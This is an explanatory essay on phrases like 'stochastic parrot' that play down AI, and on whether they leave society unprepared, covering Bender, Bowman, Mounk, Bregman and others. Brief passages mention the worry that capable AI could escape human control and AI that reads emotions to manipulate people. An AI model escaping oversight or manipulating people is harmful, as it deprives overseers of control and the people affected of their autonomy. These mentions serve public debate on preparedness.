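# Dismissive descriptions of AI and society's preparedness for advanced systems

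## Where the dismissive descriptions came from and what preparedness means

Dismissive descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI) are popular phrases implying that an AI system can do little, or that its abilities are not real. The best known is "stochastic parrot", which researchers coined in 2021 for programs that produce text. "Spicy autocomplete" likens a chatbot to the next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard. "Blurry JPEG" comes from a 2023 New Yorker essay in which the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web that keeps the gist and loses the detail.

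Some writers think these phrases lead people to underestimate AI and so leave society unprepared for it. The AI researcher Samuel Bowman has named the underlying error "underclaiming". Others think the phrases are fair, or at least that they support sound caution about where to use AI. "Stochastic parrot" started out as shorthand for a fairly specific argument about one kind of program, though most people in this debate treat the phrases as slogans.

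### How a large language model produces text

That kind of program is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict and produce text. A neural network of this kind is a very large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by its training task, which is to predict how likely a token (a word or a fragment of one) is given the text around it. The LLMs behind chatbots are trained to predict the next token from the text before it.

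Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." The training program feeds the first five words to the network, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Perhaps "mat" gets 20%, "floor" gets 15% and "moon" gets almost nothing. The program then looks up the real next word and calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. At 20% the penalty is about 1.6, and at 80% it would have been about 0.2. The program adjusts all the network's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next word, repeating this process an enormous number of times. Any rules of grammar or facts, such as the capital of France, that end up in the parameters are there because they improved the predictions, not because someone typed them in.

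The program writes by running the same formula in a loop. The formula takes the user's text and produces a list of probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text, and runs the formula again on the longer text. The random draw is the "stochastic" part. Communications of the ACM describes the output as growing into sentences and paragraphs one word at a time.

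Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were building them into speech recognition software. Early versions usually looked back at five words or fewer. The transformer, the design that today's LLMs use, takes in far longer stretches of text, and developers found that it kept improving as they made it bigger. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Many people in the field did not foresee what was coming. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that its 2019 article on BERT never used the phrase "large language model".

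An LLM trained only to predict the next token continues text, but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well write three more, as if continuing an exam paper. So developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers train a second network to predict those judgements, and then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher.

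Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable result. The LLM makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks which attempts reached the right answer or passed the tests, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The LLM still produces one token at a time, but its choice of tokens now depends partly on what people liked or what solved the problem, and not only on what is likeliest to come next in web pages. Chatbots with this later training reached the public after the term "stochastic parrot" was coined, which is one reason people now argue about whether it still fits.

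### The octopus

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" goes back to a 2020 paper by Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) responded to other researchers who wrote that models such as BERT "understand" language. Bender and Koller thought this was hype, and that it was spreading from academic papers into the press.

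They define form as anything in language that one can observe, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker wants to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A language model sees only the expressions in training, so they argue that it has no basis for working out the pairs, however much text it gets.

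The paper became famous for a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate desert islands and can telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

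This works for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that to similar-looking messages, and A may well be content with it. Later a bear comes after A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. O can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller typed much the same plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

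They also argue that the catapult reply made sense only because A assumed there was a person at the other end with something to say, and A did all the interpreting. The 2021 paper relies heavily on that idea.

The thought experiment is an argument about what is possible in principle. Bender and Koller also had some evidence about the models of the day. Earlier researchers had found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of following arguments, but that its score fell to chance once they added examples that made telltale words useless as clues. This is good evidence that BERT was using shortcuts on that test, but it can't show what every later model does.

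The claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only systems trained on form alone, and Bender and Koller allow that LLMs may turn out to be important components of a fuller solution. Their second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no samples of what any program outputs when it runs. They define a program's meaning as the link from its inputs to its outputs, which is missing from the training data. Whether a system that lacks meaning in this sense must also fail at practical tasks is a separate question, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

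### What the 2021 paper argued

The octopus paper reached a wider audience later, when Elizabeth Weil retold it in a New York magazine profile of Bender. The parrot paper drew attention before it was published. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a co-author who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper (Google described it as a resignation). According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week, presumably on the relative scale Google uses for search interest. Google later dismissed another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

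Little of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is about parrots. Bender and colleagues begin with the environmental harm and expense of large models. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The search explains much of that figure, since a single training run of a basic BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also cite the same researchers' estimate that using this kind of search to gain a tenth of a point on a standard score for English-to-German translation cost an extra $150,000 in computing. Such expenses limit who can do research at all. The people harmed by the environmental effects also rarely benefit from the models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100,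 and nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

Developers were scraping so much text from the internet that nobody could say what was in it, a problem Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt". They warn against assuming that a huge collection must be a fair sample of humanity. GPT-2's developers, for instance, gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that 67% of US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data could make things worse. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", which removed pornography and also, very probably, a lot of writing by and for LGBTQ people.

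A model trained on such text picks up its prejudices. Other researchers had shown that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues expected these prejudices to reinforce themselves as people published the output and developers scraped it to train the next model.

The parrot metaphor is part of an explanation of why people would take such output seriously. When people read, they automatically picture someone who means something by the words. They do the same with an LLM's text, though on this account nobody meant anything by it. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."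 The practical worry is that such text enters conversations with no one answerable for whether it is true. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so nothing in it looked wrong.

In *🎯🦜*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, goes through the definition sentence by sentence. He respects the paper but accepts some parts of the passage more readily than others. The passage says that an LLM's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader hardest to accept, since a whole industry now tunes the text to an imagined reader, partly through human feedback. He also notes that the claim that the training data never included anyone sharing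 thoughts with a listener is easy to rebut, because much of the internet is people doing exactly that. He answers that the data contains the surface of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. This answer preserves the claim but makes it about intent, which is harder to test than a claim about data.

Bender and colleagues mostly asked developers to plan. They wanted developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before starting, and to collect only as much data as they had the budget to document. They suggested "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They also wanted developers to find out early who might be hurt, including people who would never use the product. They raised the possibility of watermarks to make machine-written text detectable, and asked the field to pursue research that didn't depend on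 ever larger models. They warned most sharply about programs that imitate people convincingly, and thought the effects of this work needed far more study.

### How the phrase got away from its authors

Bender and her co-authors thought the parrot section was the shaky part of the paper when they wrote it. Bender explains why in an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*. In late 2020, she and her co-authors were warning about a flood of machine-written text that had barely begun. Most people were not yet using language models to write. The models were components of larger systems, where they might help transcription software choose between two phrases that sound alike.

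When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the phrase "stochastic parrot" gained a widely known subject. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In March 2023 the authors and their guests held an event, recorded in DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, to review which of the paper's warnings had come true. The American Dialect Society then made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". In January 2024 a Wall Street Journal headline, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, used this phrase about language models as a name for AI in general: "'Stochastic Parrot': A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent".

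The phrase also became a label for one side in arguments about AI. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* is an account of a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an LLM. In the 2025 interview, Bender says that people who identify strongly with AI took the phrase as an insult to the machines, then began using it to insult other people. She considers it plain description to say that a language model has no inner life, but dehumanising to say so of a person. Altman's tweet bothered her because it raised up the machine by dehumanising people.

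Bender has other regrets about the wording. She would rather people thought of the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than of the bird, since real parrots surely have inner lives of some sort. But LLMs mostly don't repeat their training text word for word. She answers that "stochastic" covers this, because the system recombines what was in the text at random, according to the probabilities. That is a fair reading of the term, but she admits that most people don't know the word "stochastic", and someone who hears only "parrot" will picture a machine that repeats things.

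In March 2026, Mitchell published a post saying that she and her coauthors had meant the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models and not for "AI". In June, Bender gave an interview to IEEE Spectrum. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase applied only to LLMs that generate synthetic text, not to all AI, and that she had not intended it as an insult. This fits her criticism of the term "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never picked out a coherent set of technologies, and that it lumps programs for predicting the shapes of proteins together with chess engines and chatbots. On that view, the claim "AI is a stochastic parrot" is confused because "AI" doesn't refer to one coherent kind of thing.

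In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, from the same month as the Spectrum interview, Bender still holds that LLMs do not reason or create. Her corrections concern which machines the phrase covers and the spirit in which people should use it. They don't address a change in its meaning that matters more for preparedness. The paper used the parrot to explain why fluent text is risky when no one stands behind it, but in everyday use the phrase has come to mean that the machine can't do much.

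### What preparedness means

Preparedness here means the laws, institutions, defences, skills and plans in place before an effect of AI arrives. It doesn't include worry about the effect or a good response put together afterwards.

A society is prepared for a bank's software to turn down a loan, or a city's to cut off benefits, if the person affected can demand an explanation and reach a human official with the power to reverse the decision. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to contest some decisions that a machine makes alone. Such a right needs a statute and staff to hear appeals, so the work of setting it up has to start well before the first wrong decisions go out.

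Software flaws are another example. Nearly every large program has mistakes that could let an intruder in, and an AI system that is good at finding them helps both attackers and defenders. Preparedness means that the maker has written a repair, called a patch, and that the hospital or water company running the program has installed it before anyone attacks, though installing it is often the slow part.

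Plans for job losses are the third example, and probably the hardest. If AI takes over a large share of the work in some occupation within a couple of years, people will need unemployment insurance that can handle a rush of claims, and retraining courses with teachers and places available. Both need funding, which legislatures are slow to approve.

Support for these measures depends on different beliefs about AI. Appeal rights protect people from AI errors, so someone who thinks AI is feeble has good reason to want them. Patches protect against attackers whose AI works well, so the same person may see no urgency in patching, or in planning for job losses. A low opinion of AI could therefore weaken some kinds of preparedness while leaving others unaffected or even strengthening them.

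People who complain that dismissive descriptions leave society unprepared are claiming that these descriptions change what people believe about capability, meaning what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task. Those beliefs then affect what people treat as urgent, and therefore what preparations they make.

Dismissive descriptions may not change what people believe about AI, those beliefs may not change their priorities, and their priorities may not lead to action. An office worker may hear "spicy autocomplete" a hundred times and still judge the chatbot by how it handled last week's spreadsheet. Or the worker may already have thought little of AI and picked up the phrase because it fit, in which case the phrase didn't cause the belief. A legislator can be sure that AI is powerful and still give housing priority. Another legislator may treat AI as urgent, but the bill dies in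 committee anyway. And a software company may patch its flaws on time because its insurer insists on it, whatever its managers think about AI.

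## The case that dismissive descriptions leave society unprepared

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman made the first full academic case that playing AI down leaves society unprepared. He was criticising his colleagues in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He thought many of them had reacted to hype by writing as if the best systems were much weaker than they were. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society, published the final version in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

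The systems he discusses are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what AI can do now. His cases are still worth studying because they show how a true finding about one system becomes a false impression of AI systems in general.

### How true results mislead

In 2017 the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a program that added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The additions misled software taking the test, but not people. The best system in the study scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test, but only 39 and 50 on two sets of altered passages. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on those sets. Yet Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that cited the 2017 result without naming the model that had failed. One of them used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems" in general.

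The newer scores don't make the 2017 finding false. XLNet scored 89 on the ordinary test, and the distracting sentences in the harder set lowered its score by 20 points, compared with 42 for the older system. About half the weakness remained, but readers of the 2020 papers could not have learned from them that it had shrunk.

Part of the problem is that published analyses lag behind the models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a major 2021 conference that analysed language models. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018, although newer models ran on nearly the same code. On one test of common sense, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later relative called DeBERTa got 96%. Bowman grants that careful analysis takes time, and that researchers often pick an old model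 so that they can reproduce earlier results. But anyone surveying the literature will compare the successes of this year's models with the failures of models from three years ago, and may well decide that the successes aren't real.

Other researchers read too much into the octopus paper. Bowman thinks Bender and Koller's argument is sound under some definitions of "meaning", including theirs. But on their definition, a translation program could build a rich model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, translate superbly, and still have no access to meaning, because it built the model from text alone. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well the program translates, though some papers cited it as if it could. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for example, cited Bender and Koller as showing that no system can learn meaning from form alone, and then proposed an adjustment to training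 that still used only form. If the argument is right, their adjustment can't supply meaning, so anything it does fix was a fault in particular models rather than the limit Bender and Koller had in mind.

Bowman's last group of cases involves tests that people build to make a model fail. A writer tries out questions on the model and keeps the ones it gets wrong. Even if the model answers 99 questions in 100 correctly, the writer can collect a thousand failures, and the model will score zero on the resulting test. Similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, since some questions have no agreed answer and the writer could keep only those where this person differs from the majority. These tests help find weaknesses, but readers can learn almost nothing about ability from the raw score. Bowman found papers that quoted such scores without explaining how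 the questions were chosen. His examples include the stochastic parrots paper, for its description of a related method in which weak models filter the test questions. Bender and her co-authors had cited results on data of this kind as evidence that the models had no real understanding.

Bowman attributes much of this to a well-meant reaction against hype. Ordinary academic incentives probably explain some of it just as well. Researchers with a new method to publish have good reason to make existing methods look bad, and Jang and Lukasiewicz were offering a repair for the flaw they described. Academics also copy citations from one another without rereading the original. If so, asking critics of AI to tone down their language would correct only part of the false impression.

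### The delay has grown

Ten papers is a small sample, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) has since examined 18,574 papers that test LLMs in medicine, law, education and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

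The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't report when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date about six months before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but the true gap could be well below the headline figure.

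Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 papers and finds that the average delay between a model family's release and a paper about it was just over six quarters by mid-2026. Researchers had been switching to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. If they had kept to the mix they used in 2023, the delay would have been nearly eleven quarters.

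Faster peer review alone would not fix this. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing LLMs. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor was out. Of the journal articles with usable records that appeared after a successor, about four in five reached the journal when the successor was already out. Gabashvili points out that a successor doesn't make the original finding wrong and may not do better on the task in question.

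In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to test whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they couldn't confirm this. Optimists seem to test old models too, so underclaiming looks less like a habit of sceptics. It is still a problem, because a paper reporting that a 2023 model passed an exam also gives a low estimate of what a 2026 model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or LLMs as a class instead of the particular models tested.

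### Why it might leave people unprepared

Bowman describes two ways that underclaiming does harm. One is that critics lose credibility with the people they most need to persuade.

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications, and researchers suspect that it marks down women. They want the company to stop, so they emphasise that the system doesn't understand language. The hiring manager has watched it sort thousands of applications and thinks it does the job well. The manager decides that the researchers don't know what they're talking about and ignores their warning about bias, which was correct. The manager never meets the applicants who are harmed, so sees nothing to contradict this decision.

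Dismissive descriptions can weaken even the case for a right to appeal AI decisions, which a low opinion of AI ought to strengthen. Critics still have to persuade the people who run these systems and can see them working, and "it's only autocomplete" is a bad way to start. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is open to this objection because it presents its evidence of prejudice in training data alongside the claim that the output has no meaning behind it.

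Bowman supports this with reasoning, but offers no survey of managers and no case of a company that ignored a true warning because of an earlier exaggeration. The argument is also stronger for voluntary changes than for legally required ones, because a regulator can order a company to audit its software even if its managers distrust linguists. Researchers could test the argument fairly easily by telling one of two groups of managers that the system understands nothing, then giving both groups the same evidence of bias and seeing which group acts on it.

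The other harm is that people can't plan for effects they don't expect. Bowman predicts that language technology will keep improving, if only because computing keeps getting cheaper. Better systems will change education, medicine and law, and will also make surveillance and misinformation campaigns more effective. Most of these effects depend on the technology working well, so someone who thinks it doesn't work has no reason to plan for them. Planning requires technical research, new institutions and new rules, all of which take years. Researchers can't do that research without an accurate picture of current systems, and they can't persuade governments to act while denying real progress.

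Bowman extends this to the worry that very capable AI could escape human control or make whoever builds it unaccountable. He doesn't treat the arguments for these dangers as conclusive, but he thinks his colleagues should engage with them either way. If the dangers are real, the field should put more effort into safety and less into building larger models. If they aren't, people who understand language models are well placed to correct the mistake, but only if others trust what they say about the models' capabilities.

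A dismissive description of AI that delays concern by a couple of years could do a lot of damage even if everyone later drops it, because preparation takes time. Suppose a government needs three years to get ready for large job losses. If ministers dismiss AI until the layoffs begin, they may change their minds within a week and still be three years late. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that dismissive descriptions influence ministers. Bowman shows that misleading claims spread from paper to paper, but he doesn't show that any minister or official believed them, or would have prepared sooner without them.

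### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports that a model failed a test should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the testers set out to trick that model or one like it.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a useful example, the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They invented both the headline and the study behind it, but based the study on common features of papers from 2026. The researchers in it test GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They give it no worked examples, no web search or other tools, and no option to reason at length before answering. The abstract then reports that "LLMs" fail, and a journalist changes "LLMs" to "AI".

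Under Bowman's rule, the journalist would have to name GPT-4o mini and add that much stronger models were available. The example doesn't say how the researchers chose the cases. If they picked ones that an earlier chatbot had got wrong, rather than taking them from ordinary patient records, readers need to know that too. The headline might become "Small 2024 chatbot fails at diagnosis without web search". This is duller, and it doesn't imply that a better model would pass. Gringras and Salahshoor note that nobody knows whether one would until someone runs the test again. The result might still matter a lot to a clinic whose staff use a similar free chatbot.

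The rule needs one update. In 2021, readers could learn most of what they needed to know from a model's name. Now the same model can do far better or worse depending on whether it has tools and time to reason. Only about a fifth of the full papers on models with a reasoning option disclosed whether the researchers had switched it on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist to cover such settings.

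Bowman also deliberately limited his rule to failures, because developers tend to check that each new model can repeat the last one's successes and hope it won't repeat the failures. An old success is therefore a better guide to what current models can do than an old failure. This reasoning is sensible, but a company's demonstration can also mislead people, and Bowman accepts that a matching rule for successes might help.

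### The argument goes public

In 2025 and 2026 several writers made a version of this argument to a general audience, and most of them used a harsher word than "underclaiming". Yascha Mounk's 2025 essay *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* describes three forms of what he calls AI denialism in the press. The crudest is the claim that AI is incompetent, which he thinks anyone who uses a chatbot can see is wrong. A more sophisticated form is the claim that AI is just a stochastic parrot, and the third is that AI won't affect the economy much.

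Mounk accepts that chatbots predict the next word, but answers that this "does not magically make the prodigious abilities of artificial intelligence disappear". If a program does in seconds what used to take skilled people weeks, it will change the world however it works inside. This is the best short reply to the common use of the phrase, and it's close to Bowman's point about the translation program. Mounk also suggests that human intelligence may itself depend on matching patterns. That idea is much more speculative, and his main argument doesn't need it.

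His third grade fits the label least well. Mounk admits that large-scale disruption of office work was "so far conspicuous by its absence" when he wrote. He attributes this to the time organisations take to change, and gives the example of medicine, where strict regulation and powerful professions slow change. He may be right, but an economist can fully accept what AI can do and still expect small effects over the next decade, because that forecast is about hospitals and firms.

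The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, replied that Mounk argues by assertion and that few sceptics think AI is totally incompetent. He writes that the parrot description is true because of how the systems work, and that it "doesn't matter what LLMs can do". If so, the description can't be used to judge what LLMs can do, or whether to prepare for them. But deBoer then uses it to judge their abilities, writing that ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1978 games console because it "literally cannot reason". This is a fairly clear example of the inference that worries Mounk, from how a system works to what it can do.

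In a late 2025 article for Big Think, Louis Rosenberg argues that the public has accepted stories about a bubble and "AI slop" because society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, over the prospect of humans losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth. "Denial will only make us unprepared," he concludes. He is particularly worried about AI systems that read people's emotions from their faces and voices and use this information to manipulate them. He thinks only strict regulation could prevent such manipulation.

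Rosenberg has good evidence of fast progress. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write simple, readable programs by 2033. By 2025 an OpenAI system had beaten every human team in the final of the leading university programming contest. He has no evidence for the grief, though, and any disagreement with this sort of diagnosis can count as a symptom. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objects that the label lets people skip the argument, and Bender answers in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that opponents of AI are knowingly refusing it rather than failing to see it.

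Rosenberg is also the chief executive of an AI company, Unanimous AI. The note about him at the end of his similar article for VentureBeat doesn't mention this, describing him instead as a pioneer of augmented reality and a longtime AI researcher. His job is a good reason to be wary when he explains public doubt about his industry as a psychological defence. It doesn't make the survey or the contest result any less true, though, and his call for strict regulation doesn't look like marketing.

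### Left-wing magazines and a failed forecast

*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), published in Transformer in February, narrows the charge to the left. It quotes four left-leaning American magazines that describe AI in very similar terms. The Nation compares what AI knows to what a calculator knows, and The New York Review of Books says chatbots regurgitate fragments of old text. Kagan-Kans traces this language back to Bender, whose 2021 paper had about 8,000 citations by then, and thinks most people who repeat it believe they are describing what the machines can do and don't realise they are taking sides in a dispute about the philosophy of language.

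Kagan-Kans also suggests why the left in particular would think this way. Researchers who expected fast progress tended to move to companies, which had the computing power, so the ones who stayed at universities were more sceptical. People who trust professors and distrust companies hear mostly from the sceptics. They also get their information late because academic publishing is slow, a point the figures on delay support. On this account, the left waits for a bubble to burst when it should be working out how to regulate AI or prepare for it.

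The best example is a forecast in the magazine n+1, whose editors wrote in autumn 2025 that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's rapid improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." Transformer points out that three strong models soon followed: Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. RealClearBooks' *Large Language Muddle* (2025), an excerpt from the editorial, is dated 18 September, so the gap was nearer two months than the "weeks" Transformer gives. The forecast was still wrong, and AI kept improving through 2026.

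Kagan-Kans calls the editorial a "stirring call to non-action", but the full text, which Truthdig reprinted, makes that description harder to accept. The editors do endorse the phrase "stochastic parrots" and want people to repeat such points insistently. But they also write that AI threatens mass unemployment among translators, illustrators and others. They want teachers to return to in-class exams and publishers to refuse machine-written work. They hold up the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract as a model because it stops studios from replacing writers with AI or making them use it. Such a contract is a way to prepare for job losses, and the editors supported it even though they underestimated how fast AI would improve.

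The same essay reports that 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This gap is consistent with the idea that the left is missing out, but it would also be consistent with a left that rates AI highly and objects to it, because the statistic doesn't measure what either group thinks AI can do.

### The comparison with climate denial

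Kagan-Kans compares these magazines to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct and sounds reassuring, but it is little help in judging warming, because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation in a way that nitrogen and oxygen don't. People argue the same way when they say AI "only predicts the next word." They add "only" to a true statement about how it works and use that in place of evidence about its effects.

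The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman builds his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* on a comparison between AI sceptics and people who denied climate change. The deniers, he writes, first said there was no warming, then that humans weren't causing it, and then that it wouldn't be that bad. He thinks AI sceptics have shifted their position in the same way. They first called AI "spicy autocomplete", then claimed it could mimic but never reason, then said no serious business used it, and finally called it a bubble.

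To show that AI's capabilities are rising, Bregman cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of coding task that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes, then 40 minutes, then 6 hours in 2025, and 12 hours in early 2026. These figures don't show what AI can do reliably. Bregman adds that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. He also disputes a popular statistic from an MIT report, that 95% of company AI projects fail. According to Bregman, the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never tried a project, and about a quarter of those that did put AI to use succeeded within six months. Citing the 95% as a failure rate is the kind of underclaiming that Bowman described.

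The climate comparison is a good argument against the bad inference but a less accurate description of the people involved. Climate scientists had measured the warming and largely agreed on its cause, so someone who rejected it was rejecting a well-tested finding. AI's current abilities can be measured in a similar way, but its effects on jobs or democracy over the next ten years cannot, and experts disagree about them. The financial incentives also differ, because oil companies gained when people doubted the science, whereas AI companies gain when people believe their products are powerful. Someone who distrusts claims about AI for that reason may be wrong, but is not acting like someone who believed an oil company.

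Another problem with Bregman's story about moving goalposts is that different people may have held the different positions. He says Noam Chomsky, Bender and Gebru were convinced that AI would soon hit a wall, but the 2021 paper makes no such prediction. He also applies the word "denial" to people who refuse to engage and just want to stop AI. Some of them want to stop it because they think it is dangerously capable, so they aren't underestimating it, though they may have chosen a bad policy.

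### Whether the phrases are a cause

All of these writers want people to take AI more seriously, and they mostly argue for this by showing that AI is powerful. This is evidence that the phrases mislead if people take them as claims about ability, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Bowman comes closest to showing a causal effect, because he points to particular papers that overstated a result from an earlier one. Kagan-Kans shows that the language spread, using quotations and plausibly tracing it from Bender to the magazines. Mounk and Rosenberg mostly describe what other people believe and then argue that they're wrong.

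Some of their own evidence suggests that people underestimate AI for reasons other than dismissive slogans. The computer scientists in Rosenberg's survey badly underestimated AI at least a year before the phrase "stochastic parrots" appeared. Bregman suspects that many sceptics tried ChatGPT once in 2023, watched it fail to write a limerick and never went back. He also blames news editors for keeping Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, off their front pages.

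On Rosenberg's theory, the phrases would be a symptom of fear. If people are in denial because AI frightens them, they will use whatever dismissive words are available, and would find others if these went out of fashion. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, Josh May similarly thinks that intellectuals and artists pick up weak arguments against AI because they are anxious about their work and status and angry at technology companies. If he's right, correcting the arguments won't do much to relieve the anxiety behind them. The phrases could still do some harm by giving frightened people a respectable reason to stop reading, but that is a smaller role than "denialism" suggests.

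Belief also does not reliably lead to action, and Mounk is the clearest example. He concludes that the sooner people face up to AI, the better their chances of being prepared, but just before that he admits that he finds it hard to act on his own belief. He is convinced that AI is, if anything, underhyped, yet most of the articles that he and his colleagues publish in their magazine, Persuasion, have nothing to do with it.

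## The case that the descriptions are fair and that hype is the greater danger

Emily Bender has read Rosenberg's essay on AI denialism and doesn't think it describes her. The word "denialism" implies that people who oppose AI are frightened, badly informed or hoping it will go away. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) answers that they reject the industry's premises that "AI" is a thing at all, that it is inevitable, that it has "promise", and that it will bring an era of unlimited productivity.

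Bender is also replying to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam have taken themselves out of the conversation about limiting its harms. She points out that she and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote a book about those harms, *The AI Con* (2025). She also mentions activists who fight enormous data centres, unions that resist technology their members never agreed to, and teachers who help students see through the companies' marketing. She herself wants to help shape rules on data and labour that "bring these companies to heel". Other issues of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that carried her reply, cover a 24-hour strike by ProPublica journalists over possible AI layoffs, the use of AI on emergency calls in Seattle, and Amazon's surveillance of its delivery drivers.

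Much of Bender's list is preparation, as the Hollywood writers' contract was. A union deal that rules out AI layoffs protects workers whether the software is good or bad. So the complaint that critics have opted out of preparing is wrong about her. Her list is still selective, since nothing on it would help a hospital patch its software.

Mollick also asked critics to try as hard as they can to make AI work, since that would be the most stringent test of it. Bender refuses because she doesn't think it is her job to test the companies' products or to build test cases that they can use as proof. Her complaint about unpaid work is fair, but a critic who won't test new systems may not notice when an old failure has gone away, which was Bowman's worry about his colleagues. A hard test can also show that a product fails, so testing needn't be a favour to the companies.

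### The trouble with the term "artificial intelligence"

Bender won't use "artificial intelligence" as a name for any technology. She complains that the name covers no coherent set of things, and she traces this problem to its origin. John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and Bender thinks it was marketing even then. McCarthy and his co-authors needed one label for problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and they wanted to distance themselves from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

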